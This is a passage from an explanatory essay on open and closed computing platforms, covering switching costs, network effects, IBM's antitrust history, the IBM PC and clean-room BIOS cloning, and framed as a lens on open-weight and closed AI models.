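# Open and closed computing platforms since IBM and Apple in the 1980s, and what they suggest about AI developers

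## What do "open", "closed" and "lock-in" mean for a computing platform?

A computing platform is a product that other firms build on, such as a computer, an operating system, or an artificial intelligence (AI) model that a developer offers to other companies' programmers. Dominant firms have been opening their platforms to outsiders and closing them again for more than half a century, and people arguing about AI now mainly cite three cases. IBM, long the largest computer company, launched a personal computer in 1981 that anyone could build for, and other firms soon copied the whole machine. Apple let almost nobody else make its Macintosh computer and eventually became one of the most valuable companies in the world. The student Linus Torvalds began Linux, an operating system that anyone may copy and change, in 1991, and it replaced several expensive rivals. Some writers infer from IBM and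 Linux that developers of closed AI models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service or its licensed partners, will lose control of their market. Others cite Apple as a counterexample, and still others think AI models are too unlike 1980s computers for any of these cases to help.

Much of the disagreement over open platforms is about what "open" means and who is supposed to benefit. In July 2026, thirty-two companies and industry groups, including IBM, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, asked American policymakers to support open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. They argued, among other things, that such models make users less dependent on a single provider, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). That is a claim about customers, while Jonathan Rosenberg of Google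 made a wider and vaguer one when he wrote that "open systems win", a line that Kaiser's *Are "Closed Systems" an Antitrust Problem?* (2011) quotes with some scepticism. A platform's success may not benefit its owner, as IBM found when its profits collapsed while the personal computer thrived, and customers of a prosperous owner may still pay too much.

### Layers, interfaces and complements

A personal computer of the 1990s combined products from different firms. Intel made the processor, a firm such as Compaq assembled the machine, Microsoft supplied the Windows operating system, and many software companies sold the programs that ran on it. *Managing Platform Ecosystems* (Parker and Van Alstyne, 2008) describes roughly the same layers in the industry: chips, assembly, operating system and applications.

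The layers meet at interfaces, the rules by which one component connects to another. One interface specifies the shape of an expansion slot and the signal on each of its pins. Another lists the requests a program can make of Windows, such as opening a file. A firm that knows the rules can make a part that fits without knowing how the component it connects to works inside. The owner may publish the rules, or an outsider may work them out by testing the product.

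Programs and computers are also complements, meaning each makes the other more valuable. Suppose an office will pay up to 2,000 for a machine and its operating system together. If the machine costs 1,800, the maker of the operating system can charge at most 200. If competition among assemblers then lowers the price of the machine to 1,500, the maker can charge up to 500 for the same operating system. A company that owns one layer, as Microsoft owned the operating system, therefore has good reason to want fierce competition in the layers around it and none in its own.

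"Open" therefore describes a layer better than it describes a whole system, and Kaiser shows how writers disagree when they apply it to whole systems. Outsiders could write software for Windows, but Microsoft alone owned it. The legal scholars Jonathan Zittrain and Tim Wu both call Windows open, while the Free Software Foundation, which campaigns for software that users may study and change, calls it closed. Zittrain and Wu disagree about the Macintosh, which Zittrain calls open and Wu calls closed. Kaiser concludes that the two labels are of little use for analysis. That seems a little too strong, since most of these disagreements disappear once a writer names the layer and says who may do what there.

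### Open access and shared control

Even at a single layer, "open" has two meanings. Open access means that anyone may build on the platform. Shared control means that no single firm governs it, so none can change the rules or end the arrangement alone. Parker and Van Alstyne make the same distinction. They call a platform open to the extent that developers and users face no restrictions on taking part, and they treat unrestricted participation at the level of the sponsor, the firm that develops the technology, as a further step. The earlier *Opening Platforms* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2008) draws a finer distinction between users, makers of complements, providers who bring the platform to users, and sponsors. An owner can open or close each role separately. For the personal computer of the 1990s, Compaq was a provider and Microsoft a sponsor.

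| Platform | Open access: who may build? | Shared control: who governs? |
|---|---|---|
| Apple II (Apple's computer of 1977) | Anyone may sell programs and add-in cards for it; only Apple may sell the computer | Apple |
| IBM PC (1981) | Anyone may sell programs and cards; from 1982 other firms also sell compatible computers | IBM at first, later mainly Microsoft and Intel |
| Android (Google's phone system, 2008) | Anyone may write apps; phone makers may copy and alter the published code | Google |
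| Open-weight AI model | Anyone may download, alter and run it, within the terms of its licence | The developer, for new versions; nobody, for copies already out |

Android is much more open on one scale than on the other. A phone maker can use the published code without asking Google, but it must accept Google's terms to include Google's app store, and Google decides what goes into the next version. Linux is at the open end of both scales. Linus Torvalds makes the final decisions about the main version, but a group that dislikes them can copy the code and develop it separately, which limits what any leader can impose.

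An open-weight model is harder to classify as open or closed, because its developer gives up control of the released version but keeps control of the next one. The signatories of the July letter conceded that released weights are beyond the developer's control, Xinhua reports, so nobody can withdraw a model that customers already hold. But the developer alone decides whether to release a successor, and may keep the training data and code private. Customers can therefore alter the model they have but cannot easily make the next one themselves.

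Opening a platform may not attract many outsiders if it is unclear who controls it. *From proprietary to collective governance*, a management paper on firms that turned their own products into shared platforms, found that opening access brought in little outside work while it was unclear who led the platform. Contributions rose once participants had an orderly way to make decisions together.

Parker and Van Alstyne argue that opening a platform speeds its growth and eases users' fear of being trapped, but also makes it easier for users to leave and lets in competitors, so the owner keeps less of what the platform earns. Economists have since tried to measure both sides of this tradeoff. Many owners look for a compromise. For example, *How open is open enough?* (2003) follows three sellers of proprietary platforms that responded to free software by mixing it with their own, hoping to gain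 its popularity without giving up control. Owners can also have good reasons to keep a platform closed. Makers of games consoles vet each game before release because, as Kaiser explains, buyers who cannot tell good programs from bad ones beforehand will pay less for all of them.

### Switching costs and lock-in

A driver who changes from a Ford to a General Motors car loses very little, but someone who changes from a Macintosh to a PC may have to replace programs and add-on equipment and relearn habits. *Recognizing Lock-In*, lecture slides by the economist Hal Varian, makes this comparison. The slides are based on a chapter of *Information Rules*, his 1998 book with Carl Shapiro on the strategy of information businesses. The switching cost is everything the Macintosh owner must give up in order to move, including money, time and lost work. A customer is locked in when the switching cost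 is high enough to keep them with a supplier they would otherwise leave.

Suppose a customer pays 100 a year, a rival charges 80, and moving costs 50 once. Over two years staying costs 200 and moving costs 160 + 50 = 210, so the customer stays. Over three years staying costs 300 and moving costs 240 + 50 = 290, so the customer leaves. Neither price has changed, and nor has the cost of moving. The customer who looks two years ahead is locked in, because without the 50 they would have gone at once, and the one who looks three years ahead is not. (A customer who stays because they like the product better is not locked in either, whatever moving would cost.)

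The highest price that the present supplier can charge follows directly. Call that price *p*, the rival's price *q*, the switching cost *S* and the number of years *T*. Staying costs *pT* and leaving costs *qT + S*. The customer has no reason to leave as long as *pT* is no greater than *qT + S*, and dividing by *T* gives

*p* ≤ *q* + *S/T*

If a rival charges 80 a year and switching costs 50, the ceiling on the supplier's yearly price is 130 for a customer who looks one year ahead, 105 for two years, about 96.67 for three and 85 for ten. The total premium is 50 in every case. The supplier in the example could therefore have kept its three-year customer by cutting its price from 100 to 96. A customer who expects to change again soon, perhaps because the technology is moving quickly, will accept a larger yearly premium than one who is choosing for a decade.

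Rivals do not sit still, of course. They can offer to pay the cost of moving, and Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Switching Costs*, notes that accompany *Information Rules*, work out what happens when they do. In their model many identical firms compete, serving a customer costs each of them *c* per period, and each offers newcomers a first-period discount. Competition pushes the discount up until it just equals the switching cost *s*. Each firm must then earn the discount back from its later prices, and if the firms only break even, with an interest rate *r*, the regular price comes out as

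*p* = *c* + *s* · *r*/(1 + *r*)

If a customer costs 80 a year to serve, switching costs 50 and interest is 10%, the regular price is about 84.55 and a new customer pays 34.55 in the first year. The firm loses about 45 on each new customer that year and recovers it at 4.55 a year from then on. A new customer is therefore worth exactly their switching cost to the firm that wins them, and a million such customers are worth 50 million.

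In this model, customers pay more later because they paid less at first, and nobody earns an excess profit. A high price to existing customers is therefore weak evidence that lock-in has hurt them, unless one also knows what they paid at the start. In *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), a long survey of the research, however, Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer judge that switching costs are more likely to raise prices on balance than to lower them. This is partly because firms with an established base stop competing hard for each other's customers, and partly because firms may spend money on wasteful marketing to win newcomers instead of lowering prices. They add that lock-in "is seldom absolute". Any customer will gain by switching if the price difference is large enough or the savings last long enough.

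Varian (1998), in *Managing Lock-In*, advises buyers to prepare for lock-in by bargaining before they commit, keeping a second supplier, choosing an open system where there is one, and keeping control of their data.

### Network effects

The value of a system often depends on how many others use it, which economists call a network effect. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes three sources of this effect. A telephone gains value directly with each new subscriber, because there is one more person to call. A personal computer gains value indirectly, because more owners attract more software. A durable product such as a car is worth more when many people own the same make, because repair shops for it are easier to find and more experienced.

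Suppose an old system is worth 20 to each user plus 0.1 for every user it has, and a new one is worth 30 plus 0.1 per user. The old system has 200 users and the new one has none, so each user now gets 20 + 20 = 40. A user who moved alone would get 30.1, counting themselves, a loss of almost 10. If all 200 moved together, each would get 30 + 20 = 50. Nobody gains by moving first, even though everyone would gain if they all moved. A user does better by following only once 50 others have moved, when the new system is worth 35.1 to them and the old one 35.

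Whether real users would stay stuck depends on what they know about one another. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) showed that firms with the same preferences and full information do not get trapped on an inferior standard. If the 200 users decide in turn, each seeing the earlier choices, and 199 have moved, the last will certainly move, since staying alone on the old system is worth 20.1. The 199th user can foresee this and moves too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier user. This reasoning fails when users are unsure whether the others want the new system. Everyone may then wait, and the better system may fail for that reason alone.

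In Katz and Shapiro's model, what a buyer will pay depends on how large they expect the network to become, so a seller can come to dominate just because buyers expect it to. Katz and Shapiro suggest that IBM's reputation as a market leader may explain how quickly it rose to the top in personal computers.

The owner of a new system can also overcome lock-in by paying early users to move. In the example, the first user needs a payment of 9.9 to break even, the second 9.7, and so on down to 0.1 for the fiftieth. The payments total 250, against a total gain of 2,000 once all 200 users have moved. A firm that owns the new system has good reason to make these payments, since it can recover the money later. If nobody owns the system, there may be no one willing to pay. On this point, at least, the theory favours closed control. Staying with an old system is not always a mistake, however. If moving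 also cost each user 12, all 200 would be right to stay, because each would gain only 10 from a general move.

Compatibility removes the problem. If the new system could run the old one's programs and exchange files with its users, someone who switched alone would get the full 50 immediately. A clone, meaning a machine from another maker that runs the original's software and accepts its add-ons, offers this compatibility. The four routes in *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) are agreement in a standards body, following a leader, leaving each user to choose, and using converters or several systems side by side.

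Firms differ predictably in whether they want compatibility. Katz and Shapiro find that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist it even when it would leave society better off. Small firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it costs more than it is worth, because part of their gain is customers taken from the larger firm. A common standard needs every firm's consent, so the large firm can block it. A small firm can build an adapter without permission, which leaves the large firm only legal defences, chiefly patents and copyright. Honeywell built such an adapter in the 1960s, a program that let its own mainframes, the large central computers of the period, run software written for IBM's.

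## How were IBM's mainframes opened to competitors?

Honeywell needed its adapter because IBM supplied its customers with nearly everything they used. Until the late 1950s IBM only rented out its machines, and the rent covered repairs, help from IBM's engineers and, once there were computers, programs. Customers therefore had no used IBM machines to sell in competition with the company, and outside firms could not easily make a living repairing equipment that IBM owned. The leases had even required customers to use IBM's punched cards, until an early decree, published by the U.S. Department of Justice, ordered the company to cancel those terms.

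### The 1956 decree

The government sued IBM again in January 1952. IBM denied the charges and settled before any witness had testified, so no court ruled on whether it had broken the law. The terms, in the U.S. District Court's *United States v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1956), dealt with these controls one by one. IBM had to offer its machines for sale as well as for rent, at prices reasonably related to the rent, and to pay its salespeople at least as much for a sale as for a lease. For ten years it had to let any customer out of a lease after one year. It had to sell spare parts to owners and independent repairers, and to license its patents at a reasonable royalty to anyone who applied. (AT&T, the telephone monopoly, accepted its own patent-licensing decree in the same week.)

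One clause, which mattered more later than it did in 1956, barred IBM from forbidding customers to attach other firms' devices to its machines. But IBM did not have to tell other manufacturers how to attach them, because its duty to share manufacturing information covered only punched-card equipment.

The right to buy IBM's computers soon produced competitors. From the mid-1960s, leasing companies bought $2.6 billion of new IBM computers at full price and rented them to users for less than IBM charged, according to the judge in a later private suit, *Telex Corp. v. International Business Machines Corp.* (Christensen, 1973). The trade journalist Hesh Wiener credits the decree with creating the independent leasing and trading businesses. When IBM asked to end the decree in the 1990s, the U.S. Department of Justice (1996) agreed only to a five-year phase-out, to protect customers and competitors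 who had relied on it when they invested.

### System/360 and the makers of compatible equipment

In April 1964 IBM announced System/360, a family of computers that could all run the same programs. Before then, customers who moved from one IBM computer to a bigger one often had to rewrite their software (John Vickers, *A Tale of Two EC Cases*, 2008). Vickers, an Oxford economist, had worked as a very junior economist on IBM's side of the European case described below.

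Compatibility helped customers but also tied them more closely to IBM. Suppose rewriting a customer's programs costs 50. Before 1964, a customer who outgrew an IBM machine paid that 50 whether the next one came from IBM or Honeywell, so the cost gave IBM no advantage. A System/360 customer could move to a larger machine in the family without rewriting anything, but still had to pay 50 to switch to Honeywell. IBM could therefore charge up to 50 more than Honeywell for the larger machine, so at most it collected what the customer saved on rewriting.

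The same design also helped competitors that made disk drives, tape drives and other attached equipment, known as peripherals. All the processors in the family used standard interfaces for peripherals, so a drive that worked with one processor worked with the rest. A drive maker only had to match one interface and could leave the customer's programs alone, whereas Honeywell had to offer a whole computer and a way to convert the programs.

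Telex, an Oklahoma firm that already made tape drives for other computer manufacturers, won a contract in 1966 to replace IBM's drives at the chemical company DuPont. According to Christensen, designing an interface to IBM's processor cost Telex $42,000. Telex's computer revenue in the United States rose from $870,000 in fiscal 1967 to $56.84 million in fiscal 1971. It later sold disk drives and printers, and then memory. It generally waited for IBM to announce a product and then offered an equivalent, which performed better in some respects. By 1973 about 100 firms were making such plug-compatible equipment, up from two or three in 1966. Peripherals made up 50 to 75 per cent of the price of a system.

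### IBM's response and Telex v. IBM

IBM set up a task force on these competitors in March 1970. Its first response, announced in September, was the 2319A, a box of three disk drives for one of its new System/370 computers, the successors to System/360. The box used a new interface that connected it to an adapter inside the processor instead of to a separate control unit, and no competitor yet had an equivalent. It rented for $1,550 a month, compared with the $2,875 that three drives and a control unit had cost. In December IBM offered a similar price cut to owners of System/360 machines, with the ordinary external control unit. Telex and the others cut their prices further and kept winning customers.

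In May 1971, after the 1956 decree's ten-year restriction on lease terms had expired, IBM introduced the Fixed Term Plan. It took 8 per cent off the rent for a one-year lease and 16 per cent off for a two-year lease. A customer who ended a two-year lease during the first year owed a penalty of five months' rent.

If a customer rented a drive for 100 a month and could return it at thirty days' notice, a rival could win that customer by charging 99. IBM's two-year plan cut the rent to 84 but added a penalty of 420 for leaving early. Six months into the lease, staying for the other eighteen months would cost 1,512, so leaving would save money only if the rival charged less than (1,512 − 420)/18, or about 61 a month. Almost all of the switching cost came from the contract rather than the equipment. Telex complained that the plan covered only the products on which IBM faced plug-compatible competition.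 IBM replied, with some justice, that most of its competitors already offered long leases with termination charges.

Telex sued in January 1972. In September 1973 Judge Christensen found that IBM had unlawfully monopolised the market for peripherals that plug into IBM computers. The final award, after trebling, was $259.5 million. He gave great weight to IBM's intent, because its staff had studied how various price cuts would affect the profits of Telex and Memorex, its two strongest competitors in disk drives.

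The Tenth Circuit reversed the decision in January 1975. *Telex Corporation v. International Business Machines Corporation* (1975) held that Christensen had defined the market too narrowly, and that it included peripherals for other makers' computers because a manufacturer could adapt its drives from one system to another. The judges also held that IBM's price cuts were ordinary competition. IBM had not sold below cost, and it expected a profit of more than 20 per cent on the 2319A. The judges upheld the finding that Telex had stolen IBM's trade secrets and ordered Telex to pay $18.5 million.

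IBM's prices are good evidence that open access helped customers. The December 1970 price cut involved no technical advance, according to the trial findings, yet the new price was still above cost. The earlier rents must have included a comfortable margin, which IBM reduced only once its customers could turn to competitors.

Two more makers of compatible equipment, CalComp and Memorex, lost their appeals against IBM in 1979 and 1980. The CalComp judges said that IBM could redesign its products to make them more attractive and had no duty to help its rivals survive. IBM was by then building more memory and control circuitry into the processor itself. Some saw this as foreclosure, a way of shutting rivals out by leaving them nothing to plug into. The change may have shut rivals out and still had technical reasons, since Vickers points out that smaller components had made it possible and faster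 processing made it desirable.

### The unbundling of 1969

IBM's software, by contrast, came free with the hardware until 1969. IBM also kept a library to which customers could add their own programs for others to use.

In December 1968 Control Data, a maker of powerful computers, sued IBM, and Thomas Watson Jr, IBM's head, announced a task force on separate pricing. The Justice Department sued in January 1969, accusing IBM of monopolising general-purpose computers. In June IBM announced the unbundling. From 1 January 1970 it would charge separately for much of its software and many of its services, which it had sold as part of a single package.

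IBM cut its hardware prices by only 3 per cent in return, which caused an outcry. A customer who had paid 100 for everything now paid 97 for the machine, so it saved money only if it could get the programs and help it needed for less than 3. Watts Humphrey, who ran programming at IBM, recalls in InformIT's *An Interview with Watts Humphrey, Part 14* that some people outside IBM were predicting a cut of 40 per cent, which he calls "nonsense".

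IBM also kept the operating systems in the price of the hardware, reasoning that a computer could not run without them. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Hugh Williams and Burton Grad* (1985), Grad, a member of the task force, admitted that the team had no theory for drawing the line there and had expected that a strong lawsuit would overturn it, but nobody brought one.

The government's case lasted thirteen years, about six of them in trial. On 8 January 1982 the Justice Department, under a new administration, dropped it as "without merit". Economists who had worked on the case still disagreed about it afterwards. Franklin Fisher, IBM's chief economic witness, argued that IBM had never had a monopoly to protect, while F. M. Scherer, an early government witness who later resigned "in dismay", reviewed Fisher's book critically. David Edelstein, the trial judge, who had also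 signed the 1956 decree, wrote publicly to the official responsible that the dismissal had done "major damage" to the judicial process. No court ordered IBM to do anything, so if the suit opened IBM's platform, it did so only through steps IBM took to avoid the suit or strengthen its defence.

### Did antitrust create the software industry?

Employbl's newsletter article *January 1, 1970* describes IBM's unbundling as a direct result of the government's lawsuit. O'Reilly's *Chapter 6. 1970 to 1979*, from a history of technology, goes further and credits unbundling with the creation of Apple, Microsoft and Oracle. Grad (2002), in *A personal recollection*, notes that many people hold the milder belief that unbundling was a pivotal event for business software.

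The best evidence for the claim comes from Hugh Williams, who also served on IBM's task force. He said in the 1985 interview that IBM acted mainly to avoid a Justice Department suit, and he was sure it would have waited another five years if it could. "There was no positive motivation," he said, because IBM was already charging for software through the price of the hardware. Williams was speaking sixteen years later, but he had no obvious reason to invent an account that gives IBM so little credit.

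Separate prices would also have helped other software firms. A firm selling a program for 100 had to persuade customers that it was worth 100 more than IBM's free one, but only 20 more once IBM charged 80. Grad remembered that several firms took programs IBM had once given away, added features and sold them, and that some of these became major products.

One objection is that independent software firms existed before 1969, and a few were already suing IBM, including Applied Data Research, which had sold a flowchart-drawing program since the mid-1960s. Another is Vickers's argument that customers wanted separate software products as they grew more experienced, and that IBM and other suppliers responded. His past connection with IBM is a reason for some caution, but Humphrey also remembered that everybody expected separate pricing. In the Software History Center's *ADAPSO Reunion* (2013), former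 members of the software trade association ADAPSO set out their complaints about IBM's policies but ended by listing the good IBM had done their industry.

Market outcomes after 1969 are better evidence than either side's recollections. Charging separately for software gave outsiders a chance to compete with IBM, but in some markets that was not enough. When IBM began to charge for its database system and for CICS, its program for handling many transactions at once, Software AG, Cincom and others succeeded in selling rival databases, but nobody made much headway against CICS. Grad could think of no technical reason for the difference. Competition did not appear in operating systems either when IBM began charging for them in the late 1970s.

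On this evidence, antitrust pressure probably determined when IBM began to charge for software, and the timing helped firms that were already trying to sell software of their own. The evidence does not show that the pressure created the software industry. The claim about Apple and Microsoft is even weaker, since Grad himself thought that any influence of unbundling on the personal computer was "pretty remotely indirect".

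### Amdahl and the operating system

IBM did not charge for its mainframe operating system, so it did not license or copyright it either, and Williams described the code as public. Anyone who could build a processor that behaved exactly like IBM's could therefore offer customers a machine that ran IBM's existing operating system.

Gene Amdahl, one of the chief designers of System/360, had left IBM to build processors compatible with its mainframes, and his company delivered its first in 1975. A customer could replace IBM's processor, the most expensive IBM machine in the room, and keep the same programs, disk drives and IBM operating system. Plug-compatible makers had already opened the layers around the processor to competition, so the operating system was now the only layer that came from IBM alone.

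IBM then tightened its hold on that layer. In the late 1970s it began to charge for its operating systems and to license them. Williams called them "marvelous moneymaking machines" and said that they were not an open market. In 1983 IBM announced that it would stop supplying the source code of new software, the text that programmers write and can read. Customers would receive only object code, the version that the machine runs, which is very hard for people to follow. Many customers had been used to altering IBM's programs, and software firms had studied the source code to see how their own products should connect. The firms could still use the interfaces IBM documented, but it became much harder to discover the others.

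So unbundling gave outsiders room to compete in applications and databases, but it increased IBM's control over operating systems. Once IBM priced these separately, it also licensed them, which gave it more control than when it had given the code away.

### The European undertaking of 1984

American courts had declined to make IBM disclose its interfaces early, so competitors turned to Europe. The European Commission began investigating in 1974 after complaints from five American-owned firms, including Memorex and Amdahl, according to Raines (1984), in *Common Market Competition Policy as a Strategic Planning Issue for Transnational Firms*. In December 1980 it accused IBM of abusing a dominant position by withholding interface information, bundling memory and basic software into the price of its processors, and refusing a software installation service to people who used other makers' processors.

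The most important charge concerned interfaces. A Commission official told Raines that IBM had published the operating principles of System/360 well before it shipped the machines, but stopped doing so as it came to dominate the market. With System/370 it released the details only when the machines shipped, which could be eighteen months after it announced them. In the meantime, neither customers nor competitors could tell whether a competitor's drive would work with IBM's next computer. Waiting for IBM was the safe choice for customers, and the complainants accused IBM's salesmen of encouraging the doubt.

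IBM answered that its interfaces were part of its inventions. Its lawyers illustrated this with drawings of the inside of a Rubik's Cube, where the invention is the way the pieces connect. They argued that a company forced to reveal its designs early loses the head start that pays for its research. This is a serious argument, but it is stronger for a product's internal workings than for the interfaces that let other products connect to it.

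The settlement followed roughly that distinction. On 1 August 1984 IBM undertook to supply the information needed to attach other firms' equipment to new System/370 hardware, within 120 days of announcement or when the product became generally available, whichever came first. It would supply the equivalent information for software once the interfaces were reasonably stable. It also agreed to sell processors in Europe with no more memory than testing required, and to disclose how competitors' systems could connect to its networks. It did not have to reveal the designs of its products, and it could charge royalties on protected information. The Commission made no finding against IBM.

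There is little evidence that the undertaking had much effect. IBM's chairman, John Opel, said that it required no significant change, according to *IBM to help others*, a newspaper report of the time. Six months later, IBM had received no requests for further details of its newest mainframes, according to Dow Jones' *Six European Computer Makers Reach Accord Aimed at Competing With IBM* (1985). In the same article, the Commission official in charge of computer cases conceded that the undertaking might not be very useful at that stage. In 1988 IBM and the Commission extended it, calling it an "effective vehicle" for settling questions about connecting other machines, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported, but both had reasons to say so. IBM still supplied about a third of all computer hardware, software and services in Western Europe, according to the *Wall Street Journal*'s *IBM to Extend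 Antitrust Accord With EC Commission Beyond '90*. IBM may have kept that share by cutting prices, however, which would have benefited customers. In 1994 IBM said that it would end the arrangement because "open" computer systems had made it unnecessary.

Opening the mainframe did not ruin IBM. Its share of American computer revenue fell from 64.1 per cent in 1952 to 35.1 per cent in 1970, by the court's figures in the Telex case, but the total grew from $48 million to $10.2 billion, so IBM's revenue from computers there rose from about $31 million to about $3.6 billion. IBM still had 40 per cent of the world market in 1980, according to *The IBM PC, Part 1*, an online history. In August 1981, the month its lawyers sent the Commission their defence of secret interfaces, IBM launched a personal computer made mostly from other companies' parts and published the specifications itself.

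## Why was the IBM PC open, and what happened when IBM tried to close it?

IBM had first tried to build a small computer in its usual way. Engineers in Boca Raton, Florida, began work on the Datamaster, a desktop machine, in 1978 and did not get it to market until July 1981. Bradley (1990), who worked on it, recalled that the project lost nearly a year because IBM changed the machine's version of BASIC, a simple programming language, to match the one on another IBM computer. With a printer, a basic Datamaster cost nearly $10,000.

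### Project Chess

In July 1980 Bill Lowe, who ran the Boca Raton laboratory, told IBM's top managers that the company could not build a personal computer by its own methods. It would have to put its name on someone else's, perhaps Atari's, according to *The IBM PC, Part 1*. Frank Cary, the chairman, disagreed. He let Lowe set up a small unit, code-named Project Chess, that reported directly to Cary and could ignore IBM's usual rules about parts, sales and service, provided it delivered a computer within a year.

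The deadline left no time to design new chips. An internal study had also found that the parts alone, bought through IBM's own supply channels, would cost more than IBM planned to charge for the whole machine. In *The Television Program Transcripts*, the script of a PBS documentary on the industry, Lowe recalls spending half of his presentation persuading management to accept outside technology, software, sales and service. IBM's own factories had to bid against outside firms, and Don Estridge, who soon took over the project, bought processors from Intel, disk drives from Tandon, power supplies from Zenith and printers from Epson.

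IBM also published how the PC's standard parts fitted together, though using them did not oblige it to. Bradley's team had learned from the Datamaster that even IBM could not develop all the hardware and software a personal computer needed. The team decided from the start to publish every interface, as Apple had done for the Apple II, which Estridge owned and tinkered with at home. Thirty years later, in the interview *IBM PC*, Bradley gave Thomsen a more complicated account. He said the team did want to invite other firms to build for the machine, but it put all the "secrets" into the technical manual because it had no time to write a proper description of the design.

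Jimmy Maher, who writes the history site The Digital Antiquarian, doubts that IBM simply threw the PC together. He argues in *The IBM PC, Part 1* that IBM had always sold mainframes as sets of parts chosen to suit each customer, and that the PC let buyers choose their memory, display and disk drives in much the same way. This explains the slots and the choice of components better than haste does, but not why IBM did so little to stop other firms from copying the whole machine. Bradley told Thomsen that he never thought of clones, although he should have, since other firms had already copied the Altair, the 1975 kit computer that started the hobby. IBM had meant to give outsiders open access, but it lost control of the platform largely by oversight.

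### Microsoft's licence

The operating system also came from outside IBM. IBM first asked Microsoft, a small firm near Seattle that supplied BASIC to most makers of personal computers, for CP/M, then the most common operating system on small business machines. But CP/M belonged to Digital Research, and talks with that company went badly from the first meeting, when the two sides spent the day arguing over IBM's secrecy agreement. Microsoft offered to find a substitute. Tim Paterson, a programmer at a local company, had written an operating system that worked much like CP/M, using a CP/M manual to work out how programs should call it. Microsoft bought all the rights to it in July 1981 for $50,000, and IBM sold it as PC-DOS.

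The contract IBM and Microsoft signed in November 1980 did not give IBM exclusive rights, so Microsoft could sell the same operating system to anyone else as MS-DOS. The Digital Antiquarian's *The IBM PC, Part 3* (2012) says Microsoft insisted on a royalty for every copy, but Bill Gates, who negotiated the deal, told PBS that IBM paid no royalty, only a fixed fee of about $80,000 plus something for special work. Retail prices support Gates's account. When IBM later offered Digital Research's system as an alternative, Digital Research insisted on a royalty for each copy, and that version sold for $240, six times the price of PC-DOS.

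The fixed fee made the right to sell elsewhere very valuable to Microsoft. The company would earn nothing extra however many PCs IBM sold, but it would earn more from every compatible machine that another maker sold. Gates said he had watched other firms build machines compatible with IBM's mainframes and expected the same to happen with the PC.

### Copying the BIOS

IBM launched the PC in August 1981. The company had estimated sales of about 250,000 over five years, but Bradley wrote that in some months it sold nearly that many. Other firms could buy the same processor and disk drives and get the operating system from Microsoft. The only essential part that belonged to IBM alone was the BIOS (basic input/output system), a small program, stored permanently in a chip, that links the hardware with the software. A program can use the BIOS to show a letter on the screen without any information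 about the display circuits. Bradley wrote most of the BIOS, and IBM printed its full code in the technical manual.

IBM held the copyright on its BIOS. An American appeals court confirmed in 1983, when Apple sued the clone maker Franklin, that copyright applies to programs stored in chips. But copyright protects a program's text, not the job it does, so a rival could write its own BIOS to do the same job. A programmer who had read IBM's version, however, might repeat parts of it without meaning to, and would find it hard to prove that they hadn't copied it.

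Clean-room copying removes this risk by dividing the work between people who have seen the original and people who have not. Rod Canion, who founded Compaq in 1982 with two other managers from Texas Instruments, explained his company's method in Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*. One engineer read IBM's code and wrote a specification describing what each part did. Another programmer, who had never seen IBM's code, wrote a new program from the specification. Canion told PBS that the specification had to be exact and took a lot of trial and error to get right. In PBS's reconstruction, a lawyer also questions each programmer beforehand to make sure that he has never taken IBM's equipment apart. If the finished program resembles IBM's in places, the company can show that nobody copied IBM's code.

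According to PBS, the work cost Compaq $1 million and took fifteen senior programmers several months. On the podcast, Canion mentioned only two software people, though he may have meant just the central step. Either way, it was cheap for a company entering a market of this size. Bradley reckoned that the published manual saved a company copying IBM only about two months.

Compaq had to match details that IBM had never promised to keep. When IBM tested its own next model, the PC/XT of 1983, some existing programs failed because their authors had assumed that each BIOS routine would sit at a particular address in memory. IBM had to move the routines' starting points back. Magazines and buyers judged a clone by whether it could run two demanding programs, the spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft's Flight Simulator, according to *The IBM PC* (2012), a historical column in a computing journal.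 Compaq announced its first machine, a portable, in November 1982 and sold $111 million worth in its first year. (PBS counts 47,000 machines and the podcast 53,000.)

Phoenix Technologies, a Boston software firm, used the same method to make a BIOS for other manufacturers. According to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*, engineers who had read IBM's manual wrote only descriptions, and programmers who had not read it wrote the code. The BIOS was ready in May 1984, and Hewlett-Packard, Tandy and AT&T licensed it. Hackaday's *Clone Wars* gives the licence fee as $290,000 without citing a source, and accounts of the fee differ. If that figure is right, firms paid $290 per computer if they sold 1,000 and $2.90 if they sold 100,000, which would have favoured large manufacturers.

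Popular histories also disagree about whether IBM sued Compaq or Phoenix. Hackaday reports that IBM sued Phoenix and lost, and that it fought Compaq too, but gives no court or date. The Silicon Underground's *Apple prevails over Franklin, August 30, 1983* reports that no IBM case over the BIOS ever reached court. Canion told the podcast that firms which copied straight from the manual "ended up getting sued", but he described no such suit against Compaq. Hackaday is probably wrong about Phoenix, because a defeat for IBM would have been a landmark for every clone maker and lawyers would still cite the case. There is no firm evidence that IBM sued Compaq over the BIOS.

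IBM did act against firms that had copied less carefully. It sued Eagle Computer in February 1984. Eagle settled at once, paid nothing, and withdrew its machines until it had replaced the BIOS, according to The Silicon Underground's *Eagle Computer*. In 1987 American customs officers in Seattle found IBM's code in computers from the Japanese company Matsushita, which agreed to pay a penalty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Matsushita to Pay IBM Over Infringement*. The copyright therefore protected IBM only against firms that would not spend the money on a clean room.

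### The PS/2 and Micro Channel

IBM also held patents on the PC, and a clean room is no defence against a patent, which covers an invention even when someone else arrives at it independently. Bradley thought the patents were a much stronger protection than the BIOS. But IBM had long licensed its patents cheaply to almost anyone, as the 1956 decree had once required, and in the PC's early years it saw little reason to change a policy designed for its much larger mainframe business. More than twenty PC clones were on sale by March 1983.

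Clone makers at first waited for IBM to release a new model and then copied it. In September 1986, without waiting for IBM, Compaq released the Deskpro 386, the first compatible computer more powerful than any PC IBM sold. It used Intel's new 80386 processor, which was much faster than earlier ones and handled 32 bits of data at a time instead of 16. IBM had no immediate plans to use the chip. The rest of the machine followed IBM's PC/AT design of 1984. Canion later told The World's *‘Silicon cowboys’* (2016) that new technology would have come out more slowly under IBM's control, because IBM released products on its own schedule. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the 386 is a good example.

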